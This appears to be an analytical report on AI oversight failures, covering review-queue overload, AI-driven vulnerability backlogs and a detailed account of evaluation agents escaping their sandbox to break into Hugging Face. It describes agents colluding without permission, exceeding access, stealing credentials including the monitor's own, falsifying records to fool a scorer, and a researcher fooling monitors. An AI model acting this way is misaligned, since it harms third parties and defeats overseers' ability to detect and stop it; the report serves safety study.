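Using safeguards that differ from each other is the obvious response, but Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid this because mixed equipment is more complex and staff are more likely to make mistakes when maintaining it. Two monitoring systems need separate updates, skills and permissions, and each is another product that could fail or let an intruder in. A small team may run two systems badly even if it could run one well.

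A second safeguard that tends to miss different cases from the first may be less accurate overall but still add more protection. Suppose an automated check misses 5 per cent of serious cases. If a second, equally accurate check misses half of those cases, 2.5 per cent still get through. If the second check instead misses 20 per cent of cases, but does so independently of the first, only 1 per cent get through. The less accurate check is then the better choice, provided that it doesn't raise more false alarms than staff can handle.

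A company can measure whether two checks really differ by giving both the same cases with known answers and counting how often they miss the same ones. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each judge against the true answers for each model it assesses. They also describe a measure by Goel and others that corrects for accuracy and accounts for the models' confidence. Such tests are less informative about rare, serious cases, because a company has few examples of them.

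Ticong suggests that organisations test their backup by temporarily removing their main AI model and checking whether employees can finish the same task with the alternative, without requesting new access or waiting for an engineer. A similar drill for oversight could reveal that the backup monitor uses the same log-in service as the main one.

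## What happens to human review when the workload surges?

Human review can fail while every system is running, because alerts arrive faster than people can deal with them. A short surge can leave a team behind for much longer than the surge lasts, and tired reviewers respond more slowly. In 2026, AI tools flooded programmers with reports of software flaws, creating a large backlog. Attackers exploited only a small share of those flaws, so a backlog's size is a poor measure of the harm it does.

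### A simple queue

If alerts arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour and a team can clear μ an hour, the average time from an alert's arrival to its resolution is 1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours. For a team that can clear 10 an hour, this is half an hour when 8 arrive per hour and two hours when 9.5 do, so adding less than a fifth to the workload makes the delay four times as long. This happens because random arrivals sometimes bunch together, and a team with little spare time takes a long while to catch up after each bunch.

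Under the same assumptions, 37 per cent of alerts take more than half an hour when 8 arrive each hour, and 78 per cent do when 9.5 arrive. A team that handled alerts in order of arrival could often miss a deadline like OpenAI's 30 minutes for severe alerts, even if it could keep up with the average workload.

A team that can review 10 alerts an hour builds up a backlog whenever more than that arrive. At 15 an hour, the backlog grows by 5 every hour and reaches 30 after six hours. When arrivals fall back to 8 an hour, the team can reduce the backlog by only 2 an hour, so clearing it takes another 15 hours and review is slowed for 21 hours in total.

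| Hours since the surge began | Alerts waiting | Wait before the team starts on a new alert |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 1.5 hours |
| 6 (surge ends) | 30 | 3 hours |
| 12 | 18 | 1.8 hours |
| 21 | 0 | none |

In general, the backlog from a surge of *s* alerts an hour lasting *d* hours takes *d*(*s* − μ) ÷ (μ − λ) hours to clear. The team's normal spare capacity, μ − λ, therefore matters as much as the size of the surge. If arrivals fell back only to 9.5 an hour, the same backlog would take 60 hours to clear. Extra staff also help more if they arrive early. Enough of them to raise the team's capacity to 12 alerts an hour would cut the recovery to 7.5 hours if they came when the surge ended, and to 4.5 hours if they came when it began.

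The model assumes that alerts arrive independently, that handling times vary randomly around six minutes, and that the team takes alerts in order and never tires. The surge calculation also ignores random variation. In practice, one fault can set off dozens of alerts at once. This lengthens the queue, but a reviewer who finds the cause may be able to close them all together. If fatigue slowed the team to 9 alerts an hour after the surge, it would need 30 hours to recover instead of 15.

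Triage, or sorting cases by urgency, changes which alerts wait. Suppose a tenth of the alerts are severe and the team always takes those first. At the peak of the surge, it would still resolve a severe alert in about 13 minutes on average, because only 1.5 of them arrive each hour. The backlog would still reach 30, but it would consist of less urgent alerts. This assumes that sorting takes no time and is always right. About nine severe alerts would arrive during the surge, and if the team misjudged one in ten, roughly one would wait for hours among the less urgent ones.

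### What tired reviewers miss

Hospitals have studied this problem in detail because bedside monitors sound constantly and most of their alarms need no action. Staff who hear too many of these alarms may respond slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive-care patients at a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, and the audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day. Nurses with research training examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8 per cent of them false.

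That study measured the burden on staff but not how they reacted to it. To find out, Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital. Their first study, published in 2015, found that nurses responded more slowly if they had heard many needless alarms in the previous two hours. A larger study in 2017 did not find that link. It covered 551 hours of care and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 needed action. Nurses did respond more slowly later in their shifts, with the typical response taking 6.1 minutes in the second hour and 14.1 minutes in the eighth.

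The nurses reached alarms for life-threatening heart rhythms in about a minute, so some of their delay in reaching other alarms was probably sensible triage. The danger is greater when a serious problem sets off an alarm that looks routine.

Reviewers can also miss a serious case while looking at it. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner. Reviewers of AI alerts could miss serious cases for the same reason if nearly all the alerts are false.

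An AI system's answer can influence the people checking it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. These radiologists were not facing a surge, so reviewers may make such errors even under a normal workload. Gaube and colleagues include time and resources among the conditions that affect human oversight, and a surge reduces the time available for each case.

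None of these experiments tested overloaded people supervising AI agents. Software security is a closer comparison, because people there now have to check very large numbers of AI-generated reports.

### The flood of software flaws

A disclosed flaw that attackers could use normally receives a public record called a CVE. The tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 CVEs for 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, had counted 100,222 a day earlier. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. However, part of the growth is due to a change in who can issue CVEs, since more organisations can now do so, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks.

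Someone has to write a fix for each flaw, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. Organisations were already falling behind on installing fixes before the largest increases in workload. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch had risen from 32 to 43 days.

Anthropic's own programme shows how the queue for fixes grows. The company uses its models to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the results, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals from May.

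| Flaws found by Anthropic's models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic's total rose by about 21 reports a day, while maintainers patched about 3 flaws a day. These rates somewhat overstate the overload. Patches take time to write, so many recent reports would still be open even if maintainers had plenty of capacity, and some reports are false alarms that need no patch.

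Possible flaws also wait for human review before they reach maintainers. The models had flagged 37,966 by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or about 17 per cent. Anthropic calls this review "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed more flaws than it has had the capacity to report. Faster review would therefore add to the maintainers' queue as it reduced the review backlog.

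VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) interprets the totals more harshly. It counts 11,813 new findings between 8 September and 2 November but only 15 new fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the gap between VulnCheck's and Anthropic's total counts of fixes to different definitions. VulnCheck counted the 217 entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the dispute, and Anthropic is describing its own programme. Even by Anthropic's count, 88 per cent of the reported flaws have no patch.

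VulnCheck also took a jump in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but the figure cannot support that claim because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) provides better evidence. It reports that different searchers are finding the same flaws more often as models improve, which makes a flaw waiting in a queue less likely to stay secret.

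For this reason, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, starting with reports made in January 2027. Earlier publication lets users protect themselves sooner, but it also informs attackers if the fix is late. The change does not increase the hours volunteers can work, and Anthropic accepts that it may put more pressure on them. It offers a suggested patch where it can, and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a project large numbers of reports. In the queue model, suggested patches raise μ and the agreed pace lowers λ.

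### How much harm followed?

Attackers used very few of the new flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) reports that the number of flaws VulnCheck newly listed as exploited was equal to 2.7 per cent of the number of new records in late 2023 and 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. In that latter half-year, exploited flaws increased by 10 per cent and records by 45 per cent. In *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Hinton (2026) reports that Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories in October and that attackers had already exploited one of them.

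Many unpatched flaws are hard to reach or give an attacker little, and attackers also have limited time, so a backlog of 4,000 flaws does not mean 4,000 break-ins. A team that first fixes the flaws most useful to attackers can leave most of the others for later with little added risk.

But harm can grow while the percentage stays stable. The share was still about 1.4 per cent in mid-November, when there were far more records than in the first half of the year. VulnCheck had by then listed 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026, 54 per cent more than the 884 that its *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) reports for all of 2025. Only 495 of the 1,363 came from the first half of 2026. If VulnCheck counted in the same way throughout, attackers began using new flaws considerably faster after June.

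The ratio also compares attacks on flaws of any age with records from the current period, and Zero Day Clock refuses to divide one by the other. Among the flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, the median delay after publication was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, so many of the flaws published in autumn may yet be exploited. Garrity thinks it is too early to tell whether attacks will catch up. The list also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and overloaded defenders probably notice fewer.

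An AI company cannot assume that its alerts would follow the same pattern. Most may be false alarms, but a single rogue deployment could do more damage than hundreds of ordinary software flaws. Whether reviewers reach the alert about such a deployment in time depends on how well they sort the queue.

### AI-assisted triage

Some maintainers have changed how they sort reports. Since 26 October 2026, curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has handled reports of low and medium severity in public and kept its private process for serious ones, which made up less than 10 per cent of the reports it received in recent years. CISA tells US federal agencies to set deadlines for fixing flaws based partly on whether a system is reachable from the internet and whether attackers are already using the flaw. They must fix the worst cases within three days.

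Such rules need reliable information about each case, and an AI system's own urgency ratings may not provide it. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Anthropic's Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. If nearly every report is rated urgent, the rating barely helps reviewers decide what to read first.

The reports can also be wrong. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a scanner that Anthropic now runs, which sends reports without human review to projects that ask for them. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner, confirmed 6 as minor and had yet to assess 9. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed. The two results are not directly comparable, because the firms count real bugs that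 a maintainer would not bother to fix, and curl is one project with few reports. Still, skipping the first review moved much of the work to the maintainers.

One remedy is to let AI do some of the sorting. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) suggests that AI tools could one day separate genuine reports from worthless ones. If a filter correctly closed 60 per cent of alerts, a surge of 15 an hour would leave 6 for people, few enough for the team in the earlier example to handle without a backlog.

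The team also comes to depend on the filter. Suppose managers cut the team because the filter works well, leaving enough people to clear only 5 alerts an hour. The smaller team can easily keep up while the filter reduces the usual 8 alerts an hour to 3.2. But if the filter fails for six hours on an ordinary day, 18 alerts pile up, and the team needs another ten hours to clear them after the filter returns. The original team would have handled the same outage without a growing backlog. A cloud failure that stops the filter could also delay the engineers who would repair it.

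A filter that wrongly closes alerts is harder to notice than one that stops working. Models often share errors, so the filter may make the same mistakes as the monitor that raised the alerts or the agents under review. People can look for wrongly closed alerts by reviewing a random sample of those the filter closes. If 1 per cent of them were closed wrongly, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. At 8 alerts an hour, a team that rechecked one in twenty closed alerts would need about 52 days to collect that sample. Rechecking more of them would reveal the fault sooner but use up some of the time the filter saved.

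In the simple queue, a team always recovers once arrivals fall far enough. EleutherAI, an AI research group, built a mathematical model in which recovery may not happen. People in the model need AI help to find and correct misbehaviour in newer systems, and they can rely on that help only while they keep correcting its faults. If they fall too far behind, they lose the tools they need to catch up. Under the group's central assumptions, about a quarter of AI's work on building new AI makes later systems harder to oversee. Many of the inputs are rough estimates, so this figure is much less reliable than the point that delays in oversight can cause further delays.

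A company can reduce the danger by keeping enough reviewers to handle the most severe alerts without AI, and by deciding which work to pause if the filter fails. Pausing work would normally reduce the number of alerts because fewer agents would be active. Anthropic limited incoming work in a similar way when it froze its training environments for a month in April 2026, but that is a long time to stop work that a company needs in an emergency.

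## How did oversight fail in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

One OpenAI team saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the tests that led to it went ahead. OpenAI ran those tests without several safeguards, including the monitors most likely to show what the agents were doing. OpenAI does not blame the incident on overloaded reviewers, and its staff looked into the alerts they received.

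### The scale of the incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant them to work alone, in isolated environments without internet access. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for something that would help them cheat.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, gives the best figures. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

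The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. A person reading one every ten seconds, without sleep, would have needed eight days to read them all, so only software could have kept up.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to cybersecurity tests, according to a Hugging Face summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The harm could easily have been greater, since the agents had gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's computing infrastructure.

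### Six weeks of signs

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know about the messages |
| Saturday 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | On-call staff traced it to the agents and let the evaluation continue |
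| Saturday 4 and Sunday 5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service until it failed, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | Staff rebuilt the service and revoked the agents' credentials |
| Tuesday 7 July | No new signal | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| Saturday 11 to Monday 13 July | No alert | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data |
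| Sunday 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | Responders began stopping the evaluation, linked it to Hugging Face on Monday and disclosed OpenAI's role on Tuesday |

The alert of 27 June was the clearest early chance to stop the run. The on-call staff worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were exchanging messages and using an internal service to move through the network, but advised that nobody needed to stop it. OpenAI reports that eight days later, the leaders handling the outage were still unaware of the messages and what they meant. By then at least two groups of employees, the team in May and the responders in June, had come across them.

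The on-call staff's reasons for their decisions are not public. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. One possible explanation is that an attack is unusually hard to recognise during a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to be attacking something. Activity that would have alarmed a bank's security team may have looked to them like a model doing its exercise too energetically.

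That excuse is weaker for 5 July. By then the responders had evidence that somebody had taken control of an internal service, and they shut it down the same day. They blocked the weakness they had found, told the software's developer about it and restarted the evaluations within two days. But repairing the service did not change the agents, which were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again by other means on 8 July. Three days later they were inside Hugging Face.

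The responders had repaired the service without finding out why the agents had attacked it. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI admits to a similar mistake about the break-in itself, which it at first understood "primarily as a security issue". A security team looks for the flaw that let an intruder in. If the intruder is the company's own model, somebody also has to ask whether the model will look for another flaw, and whether it should be running at all.

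OpenAI published two accounts on the same day in August, and they differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post uses "should" instead of "could". Both mention the benefit of hindsight, which is a fair point about the observation in May, since that may have looked like one odd agent. It is less persuasive about the restart on 7 July, because the company already knew that its agents' activity had brought down a service and that somebody had broken into it.

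### How OpenAI found out

In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the later technical report, however, the alert on 19 July concerned a separate intrusion, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind. They contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI's monitoring therefore never detected the Hugging Face break-in itself, and without the separate intrusion the company might have taken even longer to learn of it.

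Sources told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). This is consistent with the dates, since Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July. OpenAI received the alert that led to the discovery more than eight days after data first leaked from Hugging Face's servers, early on 11 July.

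Responders acted faster on that alert, but the agents still had time to do damage. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, shortly after five on a Sunday morning in California, and responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including the security monitoring tool's own credentials, and took control of one of the machines running their environment. OpenAI now expects responders to pause activity much sooner after a severe alert.

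By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that all work involving the experimental model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version that was still in use. To halt a model quickly, a company needs an accurate list of everywhere it runs, which OpenAI evidently did not have.

### Which safeguards were missing

The evaluation was not entirely unprotected. OpenAI had isolated the agents, restricted their network access and installed security monitoring, which raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Several other protections that the company uses for its public products were absent:

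- filters that block dangerous requests for help with cyberattacks
- standing instructions that tell a model to stay within its task
- an automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before an agent carries them out.

OpenAI deliberately switched off the filters to measure the most a model could do. That aim is reasonable, since testing a restrained model would understate the danger from an unrestrained one. But omitting the other safeguards did harm. In experiments after the incident, the standing instructions and software used in OpenAI's products cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and it chose which runs to test.

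OpenAI also had not extended chain-of-thought monitoring to these evaluations, although it already used it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. Leaving out this monitoring is harder to justify than removing the filters, because a filter prevents a model from showing its full ability, while a monitor that only reads and raises alerts need not interfere with the test.

OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began on Friday evening, California time, so this would have given staff most of Friday to act. OpenAI's claim is plausible because agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and some remarked that it was probably unauthorised.

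By August OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the version available in early July might have missed more. A page also helps only if the person who receives it acts on it, as the June alert had shown. Chain-of-thought monitoring would at least have given the responders better evidence, because a model's written plans are easier to interpret than traces of network traffic. Still, 46 days passed between the first signs and the break-in, which suggests that the way people at OpenAI handled warnings was as much a problem as how soon they received them.

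### Alerts at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but only after the agents had had most of a weekend to act. The last action its investigators recovered was on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours after data first leaked from its servers and after staff had cut the agents' access.

Hugging Face detected the compromise when software that uses language models to sort security signals connected several of them, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company's later technical report shows that this did not happen sooner because, although several layers of its defences produced signals during the attack, nothing raised the alerts to the severity they deserved, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains. Rob Lee, writing for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, adds that the early probes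 looked minor and that each fell below the threshold for escalation.

This is a common weakness of alert systems that score each event separately. If software alerts an engineer only when an event scores at least 8 out of 10, fifty events that score 3 will alert nobody, even if they all come from the same intruder. Agents that try many small things at once are particularly likely to produce this pattern.

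After the incident, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This implies that serious alerts could previously wait longer at weekends, but the company has not said how long they waited, or whether one went unanswered on 11 or 12 July. Faster paging would not have helped much if the software had still rated the signals as minor, so the change depends on the detection improvements Hugging Face made at the same time.

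The attack also weakened at about 01:30 UTC on Sunday 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including some of the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The number of recovered actions fell from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday. METR thinks that some outside process probably ended the agents' runs but could not establish what it was, so neither company's responders can clearly take credit for it. If something at OpenAI did stop the agents, it did so a week before the company knew about the attack.

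Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure during the clean-up, because its staff could not tell scattered test code from malicious software. Lee helped write the security industry's review of the incident, which Hugging Face's team checked, so the account is informed but not independent.

### Was this a correlated failure?

The gap in coverage fits the description of a common-cause failure. Filters, standing instructions, automatic review and chain-of-thought monitoring were all missing from the same tests because OpenAI had built its strongest protections around its products and coding agents, and ExploitGym belonged to neither group.

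These safeguards were not turned on, so arguably they did not fail, but that matters only for assigning blame, not for the length of the attack window. It is unclear whether a single person or meeting decided to leave them off. OpenAI removed the filters for a specific purpose, but it seems simply not to have extended the monitors to this kind of work. Both choices were safe only while the isolated environment held, so the company was relying on one barrier when it might have had five.

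The restrictions on internet access and on contact between agents depended on the same internal service, so once agents had learned to misuse that service, they could get around both.

Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. A team in May, on-call staff in June and the leaders of the July response each knew part of what had happened, but deciding to keep the tests stopped required knowing all of it. Similarly, at Hugging Face, the clues were spread across separate tools. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules about which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

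The human errors may have had little to do with the missing software. The security tool worked on 27 June, and the people it alerted had enough information to stop the evaluation. A company with every monitor running could make the same misjudgement. The incident therefore seems best described as a common-cause gap in automated safeguards, made worse by poor decisions and poor communication. The gap probably made the poor decisions more likely, since it left the responders without the agents' own explanations.

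In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators should concentrate on the test environment and management's decisions, because talk of "rogue" agents could help OpenAI defend itself. The timeline gives this view considerable support, since people at the company chose which safeguards to apply, let a run continue and approved the restart. But the agents' conduct still matters for preventing a repeat, because what they were inclined to do made the restart dangerous.

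### Why the weekend proves little

About 66 per cent of the roughly 17,600 break-in actions that Hugging Face recovered took place on a Saturday and Sunday. There is no public evidence that the agents chose a weekend, as some attackers do because offices are empty, and OpenAI's schedule is enough to explain the date.

Researchers began launching the evaluations on Tuesday 7 July and started further batches on 10 and 11 July. The first agents took about four days to reach Hugging Face's servers after launch, and each step followed soon after the last. One agent, for example, found working credentials on Friday and used a newly discovered weakness to extract data on Saturday. If OpenAI had restarted its tests on a Thursday, the same rate of progress would have led to a break-in on a Monday.

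The weekend may have helped the agents by slowing the people at Hugging Face, but it probably made little difference at OpenAI. OpenAI staff investigated all three of the security tool's alerts, even though each arrived on a Saturday or Sunday. OpenAI's timeline lists no alerts on the weekend of the break-in, so even a full office would have had nothing to respond to.

No outside crisis had weakened the oversight either. The closest thing to one was the outage of 4 July, which the agents caused themselves, apparently as a side effect of heavy use. The outage set them back for a few days because it drew attention to the service and led staff to take it offline. The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can get through a gap in oversight and do real damage, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would wait for one.

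### How much outsiders could check

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine researchers. OpenAI did not pay them, though it supplied roughly $400,000 worth of computing on its models. This unusual access produced most of what the public knows about how the agents behaved.

METR's investigation produced limited evidence about oversight. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise and the quality of OpenAI's response. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify it. The account of the missed warnings and the claim about what chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's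 statements.

OpenAI could also remove anything that was not already public. METR says that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

Many transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors, including one in which it left out a large amount of data, and found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was describing. They did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell.

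These weaknesses make the exact counts less certain than they look, but they do not cast much doubt on the main events. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its own records and from logs it recovered, and its dates agree with OpenAI's. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings, though CrowdStrike was working on OpenAI's side. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation even more alarming than the incident.

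Official inquiries could reveal what OpenAI's employees knew and why they let the tests continue, which is the largest gap in the account. By November 2026, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident. Unlike METR, they can demand internal messages and question staff under oath.

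## Would autonomous AI agents exploit a lapse in oversight?

AI agents have already done damage while safeguards were missing, but no public case shows an agent noticing a lapse in oversight and waiting to use it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to wait for a lapse, because OpenAI began the tests with several protections off. Agents could end up exploiting a lapse in three ways, each with different requirements.

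| Route | Ability | Motive | Knowledge of the state of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People direct agents during a crisis | agents can carry out the attack | comes from the people | comes from the people |
| Agents working on a task meet less resistance | agents can get past whatever still works | finishing the task | none needed |
| Agents recognise a lapse and wait for it | agents can act, and can hide their intentions until then | an aim that lasts beyond the current task | reliable and up to date |

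"Motive" here means the aim that best explains an agent's actions and written reasoning. It does not imply that the agent has feelings.

### People who direct agents

People who attack with AI agents still choose when to attack, so the record of human crime and fraud is the best guide to their timing. Agents mainly change how many lapses these attackers can exploit. If a storm leaves fifty companies short of security staff, a human team may attack two or three of them over a weekend, while a large group of agents could try all fifty.

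OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that defenders can no longer rely on human attackers having limited attention. It expects attackers to deliberately build and use groups of agents like the one in July, and calls this a credible near-term threat. This is a forecast from a company that sells the kind of AI it recommends for defence, and no public case yet shows people timing a large group of agents to a crisis. Still, this route needs the least new technology, because people supply the motive and the knowledge, and the July agents have already shown much of the ability.

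### Agents that meet less resistance

The evidence is strongest for agents that were simply working on a task when a barrier was missing. Besides the July incident, the clearest examples are four break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says the same outside partner built all four tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a human configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, and it got into real organisations' systems without having to look for a lapse.

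Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This suggests that such break-ins were rare, although the result depends on how well Claude, the company's own model, recognised them.

Even rare behaviour matters if enough agents are running. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a one in a thousand chance per hour of trying something forbidden because it is stuck. A six-hour lapse would see six attempts on average, and the chance of at least one is above 99 per cent. Attempts are just as frequent on an ordinary day, but working safeguards stop them. As with weekend ransomware, someone who saw only the successful attempts could wrongly conclude that the agents had waited for the lapse.

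### What the July agents were after

OpenAI traces much of the agents' behaviour in July to tasks they could not solve. Before the incident, none of its models had correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Agents that worked longer on a problem were more likely to join the board.

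Within hours of making contact, the agents found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks. They kept going because they had read a description of ExploitGym and believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they obtained their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

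The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records. In the cases METR saw, their written reasoning about this was always about the scorer, never a human reader. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. These findings are reassuring about the agents' aims, but a record that fools a scorer can also mislead a person. METR found falsified entries in the transcripts it received, while OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two organizations may be describing different logs.

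Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, argues that the agents made little effort to be stealthy or plan far ahead, but could easily have done both if they had been trying to fool human investigators. Cotra expected that within about six months of the August report, leading agents would be able to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. The July agents' work on false records makes the first claim plausible. The forecast is harder to judge, because agents that wrote openly about cheating were not yet close to hiding their plans.

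Training had encouraged some of this conduct. In one task, OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post on a practice website with a particular time stamp, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of its own environment to change the time, and training rewarded the result. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the incident. An agent with this habit can be dangerous during a lapse in oversight if it is given a difficult task, even if it has no plan against its overseers.

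### METR's two risk assessments

A lapse is more dangerous if agents can use it to establish themselves and remain active after oversight returns. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) judged that agents inside the four companies it studied plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. METR expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

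According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, but were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an opponent. They could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions. Outside artificial scenarios, though, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

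Both limits depend on the company being able to respond. In a crisis, nobody may be free to investigate, and staff who are busy restoring power cannot make a shutdown a high priority. METR's conclusion is therefore more reassuring about normal operation than about periods when several oversight systems fail together.

In a separate exercise, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR thought current models would find this very hard, because they do their difficult thinking in writing. If monitors had read the researcher's notes as they read a model's reasoning, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. This protection disappears when chain-of-thought monitoring is off, as it was for the July tests.

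In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that "low" was their best guess. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

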